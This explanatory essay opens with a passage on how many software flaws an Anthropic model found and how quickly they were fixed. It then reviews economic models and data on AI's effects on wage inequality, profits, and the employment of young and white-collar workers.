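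It is also unclear how many of these flaws could only have been found with a restricted model. TechRadar describes an academic paper in which public models such as GPT-5.5 rediscovered, under controlled conditions, some of the flaws attributed to Mythos. Rediscovering a flaw may be easier than finding it the first time, since the researchers already know where to look. The security company VulnCheck noticed several cases in which a fix seemed to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. Defenders would therefore have found some of these flaws without Mythos, and attackers might have too.

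None of these counts measures attacks prevented. A better test would be to take the flaws that attackers used in autumn 2026 and check how many were in software that Glasswing partners had scanned and how many were in similar software they hadn't scanned.

Judging by the figures, having more people to make the fixes would probably have helped more than a longer delay. In May, some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Over about three weeks that spring, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says much of the difference arose because the businesses were repairing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. Credits for using AI can save those volunteers time, but they don't pay anyone to review the fixes.

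## From individual performance to jobs, wages and ownership

Two people who work equally well with the same AI may end up with very different incomes. Suppose a translation agency pays $60 per text. A veteran finishes a text in two hours and a novice in three, so they earn $30 and $20 an hour. With AI, each finishes in one hour. If the agency keeps paying $60, both earn $60 an hour, and the pay gap closes along with the performance gap.

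But if AI lets many other people translate well enough, the agency may find someone to do the work for $25. The novice then earns $5 an hour more than before, and the veteran $5 less. The agency could also have AI translate the simple texts it used to give to novices, which would leave the novice without work. If the agency still charges customers the old price, its owners keep the savings or share them with the company that sells the AI. The person who cleans the office gains nothing, because AI doesn't speed up cleaning.

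Experiments in which everyone does the same task miss all of these effects. Lichtinger gives the example of a law firm where a first-year associate drafts memos while a partner manages clients and develops strategy. If both had to write a memo with AI, the associate would probably gain more, but that result wouldn't show whether the firm still needs an associate.

To estimate AI's overall effect on pay, economists have to model the whole labour market, including how people move between occupations. Two such models from 2026 give opposite results for wage inequality.

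### Simpler tasks and easier entry

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, predict that AI will narrow wage inequality. In their model, each task requires certain levels of manual, maths, social, technical and verbal skill. Someone who falls short of a requirement is less productive, and for each skill the model multiplies their productivity by:

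exp(−0.044 × shortfall²)

The shortfall is measured in points on a seven-point scale. Althoff and Reichardt estimated the 0.044 from the careers of Americans in a survey that began in 1979. A worker who is one point short loses 4.3% of their productivity, and one who is two points short loses about 16%.

In this model, AI can change a task in three ways. Augmentation makes everyone faster at it, automation has a machine do it, and simplification lowers the skill it requires. If AI lowers a skill requirement by one point, workers who were two points short become 14% more productive, those who were one point short become 4.5% more productive, and those who already met the requirement gain nothing.

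This resembles the levelling effect in the task experiments, but it goes further because workers in the model can change occupation. People who were underqualified start competing for skilled jobs. Their pay rises, while the extra competition holds down the pay of workers already in those jobs.

Althoff and Reichardt used language models to rate how AI would change about 19,500 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid progress. They measured inequality by the 90–10 ratio, which divides the wage of someone near the top of the distribution by that of someone near the bottom. The ratio would fall by 13% under slow progress, 24% under moderate and 33% under rapid. A 24% fall would reduce a ratio of 5 to 3.8. Average wages would rise by 28% in the moderate scenario, but wages for the top 1% would hardly rise at all.

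Simplification accounts for the narrowing of inequality, since inequality rose slightly when Althoff and Reichardt left simplification out. But people in the model learn by doing tasks that are a little too hard for them, so they learn less when tasks become easier. Average skill falls, and simplification by itself lowers average wages by about 3%.

The results are less positive once adopting AI has a cost. Using data on who used AI at work in 2024, Althoff and Reichardt estimated that adoption costs between 22% and 28% of a worker's output, with the highest cost for the slowest learners. The 90–10 ratio still fell by 15% in the moderate scenario, but average wages rose by only 0.3%, which probably means that many high earners lose. These costs may well fall as people get used to the technology.

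Job advertisements provide some support for the mechanism. Since 2022, employers have asked for less specialised expertise in the occupations that the model predicts AI will simplify most. But advertisements show what employers ask for, which may differ from whom they hire and what they pay.

The model is probably too optimistic about how easily people can enter skilled work. Apart from differences in skill, every change of occupation is equally hard in the model, so becoming a lawyer involves no special hurdle such as a bar exam. AI may enable a paralegal to draft what a lawyer drafts, but the paralegal still cannot represent a client in court. The model also has no unemployment. In an article by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, Althoff himself calls the research "the more optimistic case".

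### A race between productivity and scarcity

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, also let AI make skilled occupations easier to enter, but in their main results wage inequality between occupations rises. Their basic model replaces the five skills with one general measure of expertise, and a worker can enter an occupation only if their expertise reaches its threshold. When AI lowers the threshold, more people qualify, and those already in the occupation lose some of the extra pay that came from being scarce. But AI also makes them more productive, which tends to raise their pay. For small changes, the result is roughly:

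change in log wage ≈ [(σ − 1) × productivity gain − new entry] / (σ + ε)

New entry is the number of people who would join an occupation at current wages, as a share of its existing workforce. The parameter σ measures how readily buyers switch between the output of different occupations, and ε measures how strongly the supply of workers responds to pay.

The number of people who newly qualify for a job depends on which of its tasks AI takes over. AI could automate about 30% of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers. For teaching assistants, the automated tasks include demanding work such as grading, so the share of the workforce able to do the job rises by nearly 30 percentage points. For aerospace engineers, they are mostly easier tasks such as record keeping, so almost nobody new qualifies because the hard tasks remain.

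Few people are close to the threshold for the most expert occupations, so even lowering it a lot lets in few competitors. These occupations also get some of the largest productivity gains. The table shows the combined effect on average pay across occupations. The 90–10 ratios are calculated from Hosseini and Lichtinger's gaps in log wages.

| Scenario | 90–10 ratio | Variance of log wages |
|---|---|---|
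| Before AI | 3.2 | 0.201 |
| Lower entry barriers only | 2.9 | 0.187 |
| Productivity gains only | 3.9 | 0.253 |
| Both | 3.5 | 0.230 |

Productivity gains have the larger effect, so the ratio ends up about 9% higher than before. The increase is modest because easier entry offsets more than half of the widening that productivity gains would cause alone.

In an extension of the model, Hosseini and Lichtinger estimated how long it takes to retrain from each occupation to every other. They expect AI to cut the average from 1.15 years to 0.89. With productivity held fixed, the shorter retraining eventually lowers the variance of log wages by about 9% in the model, but only half of that drop happens within five years. In the long run, the number of lawyers and judges more than doubles and their pay falls by 17%.

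### Where the models disagree

The biggest numerical difference between the two models is the value of σ. Althoff and Reichardt use 1.57, and Hosseini and Lichtinger use 5. For example, if AI raises productivity in an occupation by 20%, new entry equals 30% of the workforce, and ε is 1, then with σ at 5 the formula gives (4 × 0.2 − 0.3)/6, a wage increase of about 8%. With σ at 1.57, it gives (0.57 × 0.2 − 0.3)/2.57, a fall of about 7%.

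When buyers switch readily (a high σ), cheaper legal work attracts a lot of new business and lawyers keep much of the gain from working faster; otherwise, most of the gain goes to clients as lower prices. A high σ therefore favours the highly paid occupations in which AI raises productivity most.

Neither value is clearly wrong. Althoff and Reichardt use the midpoint of two published estimates, 1.34 and 1.81, for 93 broad occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger use 5 in their basic model for 923 narrower occupations, which should be easier to substitute for one another. They also use 5 in their extension, where it looks high because there are only 94 groups.

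The models also differ in what they measure. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare average pay across occupations and leave out differences between people in the same job, where the experiments found the most levelling. Including those differences would make their result more equal and might reverse it. Both models depend on language models' estimates of how AI changes each task, which are hard to validate.

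RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* describes a third model, by Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle, in which real income rises by 8.7% on average and by about 9.3% for people who didn't finish high school. Carpena and Galle also assume that AI applies most to well-paid office work. In their model, though, AI partly replaces these workers, which holds back their pay, while mechanics and drivers benefit from a more productive economy. The result depends on people moving to other jobs fairly easily. If they can't, workers in the most affected occupations bear more of the loss, and pay becomes more unequal.

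The models are least informative about AI replacing workers outright. Hosseini and Lichtinger left this out of their main results because its effect depended too much on poorly measured quantities. Under plausible assumptions, the effect ranged from a large increase in inequality to a decrease.

### Who gets the profits

Althoff and Reichardt's results and Hosseini and Lichtinger's cover only wages, so overall inequality could rise even if their results are right. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, argues in *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US* that two forces could increase overall inequality. In the near term, AI may raise productivity mainly among people with high incomes, which is the widening force in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model. Later, as AI becomes able to automate more complex tasks, a share of national income may shift from workers to the owners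 of capital. GovAI presents these as likely mechanisms, not measured effects.

A hypothetical economy shows how the second force can outweigh a narrower wage gap. The lower-paid half of the population earns 20 in wages. The better-paid half earns 40 in wages and owns all the companies, which make a profit of 40, so its total income is 80, four times that of the lower-paid half. AI then raises the lower-paid half's wages to 25 and leaves the other half's at 40, so the ratio of wages falls from 2 to 1.6. The ratio of total incomes stays at 4 if profits rise to 60. It falls to 3.6 if they rise only to 50, and increases to 4.4 if they rise to 70.

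An earlier version of Meng and Chen's (2026) *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* modeled two such regimes, one in which AI reduces inequality and one in which AI increases it. Meng and Chen have since replaced the model with a study of employment, so it should not count as a current finding. The possibility it described remains open because Althoff and Reichardt's model doesn't include profits.

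Competition largely determines who receives the profits. If several companies offer equally good models, they have to cut prices, and much of the gain goes to the people and firms that use AI. The recent fall in token prices is a sign of this. A firm that uses AI may still keep the savings for its owners if it has few competitors and its workers have little bargaining power. A company with valuable data that no rival can copy may also keep the gains for its owners.

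Althoff and Reichardt mention that developing AI has high fixed costs, which favours a few large producers, but that using it has low fixed costs, which may help small businesses compete with large ones. Someone who starts a successful business with AI becomes an owner, but most workers own little capital, and getting better at their jobs doesn't give them a share of the profits.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

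The clearest warning sign so far is in the employment of people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed records of millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026. It found no evidence of widespread job losses. But in occupations exposed to AI, meaning those with many tasks that AI can do or speed up, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations.

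Experienced workers had no comparable gap. This is consistent with AI taking over tasks that firms used to give to juniors, but payroll records don't show why firms employ the people they do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI has caused. The pattern is weaker after they account for education and weaker in national surveys than in the ADP data, and some of the differences began before generative AI.

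The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 is one rival explanation, because firms hire less when borrowing is expensive. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that rates affect overall employment but don't seem to explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately.

The December 2026 version of Meng and Chen's paper checks the pattern in public data and compares it with earlier downturns. The first three columns below use employer records from 21 states to compare people aged 22–24 with people aged 35–44. In those columns, "exposed" means the fifth of industries most exposed to AI. The last column uses a household survey to compare people aged 22–25 with people aged 30–49, and measures exposure by occupation. All figures are changes in log employment, so −0.10 is a fall of roughly 10%.

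| Group | 2001 downturn and aftermath | 2008–09 downturn and aftermath | 2023–25 | Survey, July 2025–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 | 0.002 |
| Young, other | 0.062 | −0.090 | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| Older, exposed | −0.068 | −0.077 | 0.023 | 0.086 |
| Older, other | −0.065 | −0.101 | 0.069 | 0.036 |
| Relative change for young, exposed workers | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 | −0.127 |

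The last row compares the two age groups. In 2023–25, young workers did worse in exposed industries than elsewhere by 0.225, and older workers by about 0.047. The difference of 0.178 corresponds to a relative fall of about 16%.

Young workers in the same kinds of industry suffered similar relative falls after 2001 and 2008, before generative AI existed, so these industries may cut back on young workers whenever hiring is weak. But there was no recession in 2023–25. In nearly all the comparable periods Meng and Chen examined outside the 2007–09 recession, the relative change was between −0.084 and 0.083. The recent fall is therefore unusual for a period without a downturn, though that doesn't show that AI caused it.

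The survey result is more fragile. In the survey, employment of young people in exposed occupations was flat, and about 40% of the relative decline came from growth among older workers in those occupations. When Meng and Chen weighted each group of workers in the survey equally, regardless of size, the estimate shrank from −0.127 to −0.020, too small to distinguish from zero. With the same weighting, the employer records still showed a clear fall.

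Meng and Chen also tested whether exposure to AI mattered or whether whole sectors were struggling. They randomly reassigned exposure scores among industries within the same broad sector. About 12% of these random assignments produced a relative change at least as large as the real one, so the data can't clearly separate the effect of AI from sector-wide problems. Their test of interest rates was too weak to rule out an effect.

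A more direct approach is to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. In a 2025 study, Lichtinger and Hosseini found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that did not, while senior employment barely changed. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and one that already planned to cut costs might both buy AI and stop hiring juniors.

If AI caused part of the decline, that fits poorly with models in which AI opens skilled occupations to more people, because young workers lack experience and should have a lot to gain from lower requirements. The models could still be right in the long run, since the newcomers may be older people who change jobs. But workers in Althoff and Reichardt's model always find a job, so it can't represent a graduate whom nobody hires.

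### The missing white-collar jobs

The problem may extend beyond young workers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report in which the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its pace from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

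The size of the shortfall depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. If growth had slowed by about 0.65 percentage points a year after 2019 for any reason, there would be no shortfall. The decline also began less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, which seems too early for AI to have caused much of it. The report's researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

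According to the report, the missing workers are people employers didn't hire, not people who lost their jobs. In industries where AI use is widespread, the share of job advertisements for entry-level positions was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the wider economy. The drop is fairly small. If the share were normally 20%, it would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%.

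It is hard to tell from Meng and Chen's employer records whether fewer young people are being hired or more are leaving, because the answer depends on how short jobs are counted. When they count every hire, departures account for about 80% of young workers' net relative loss in exposed industries. When they count only hires who are still employed at the end of the quarter, weaker hiring accounts for over 60% of it. The difference comes from jobs that begin and end within one quarter, which only the first method includes.

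RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. It is a new non-profit with more than $500 million for education and training, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). It has a reason to draw attention to job losses, while its partners have reasons to play down their own part in them.

Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, the effect on inequality would be unclear. White-collar workers earn more than average, so weaker demand for them could narrow the pay gap between occupations. But it could also make it harder for people from poor families to get the jobs that used to lift them out of poverty.

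### Effects on wages so far

There is much less evidence on wages than on employment. The OECD's *What impact has AI had on wage inequality?* covers 2014 to 2018, before today's language models. It found no sign that AI had changed the gap between high-wage and low-wage occupations. It did find some indication of lower inequality within occupations more exposed to AI, which fits the later experiments. But this is an association, and AI then could do far less than current systems.

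In a more recent analysis, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) report that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in occupations that used AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. The fall was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners saw no significant change. If this is right, firms are keeping the gains from AI while their lowest-paid workers fall behind, which is the opposite of what Althoff and Reichardt predict.

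This evidence is weak, however. Edlich and Slok work for the investment company Apollo Global Management and measure AI use from conversations with Claude, whose users are much richer than average. Few low-paid service jobs involve much use of Claude, so Edlich and Slok's largest estimate, a 24.3% fall for service workers, probably depends on a small number of occupations. Average pay in an occupation can also fall without anyone taking a pay cut if AI allows less experienced people to enter it at lower wages. Following the same workers over time would show whether their pay fell.
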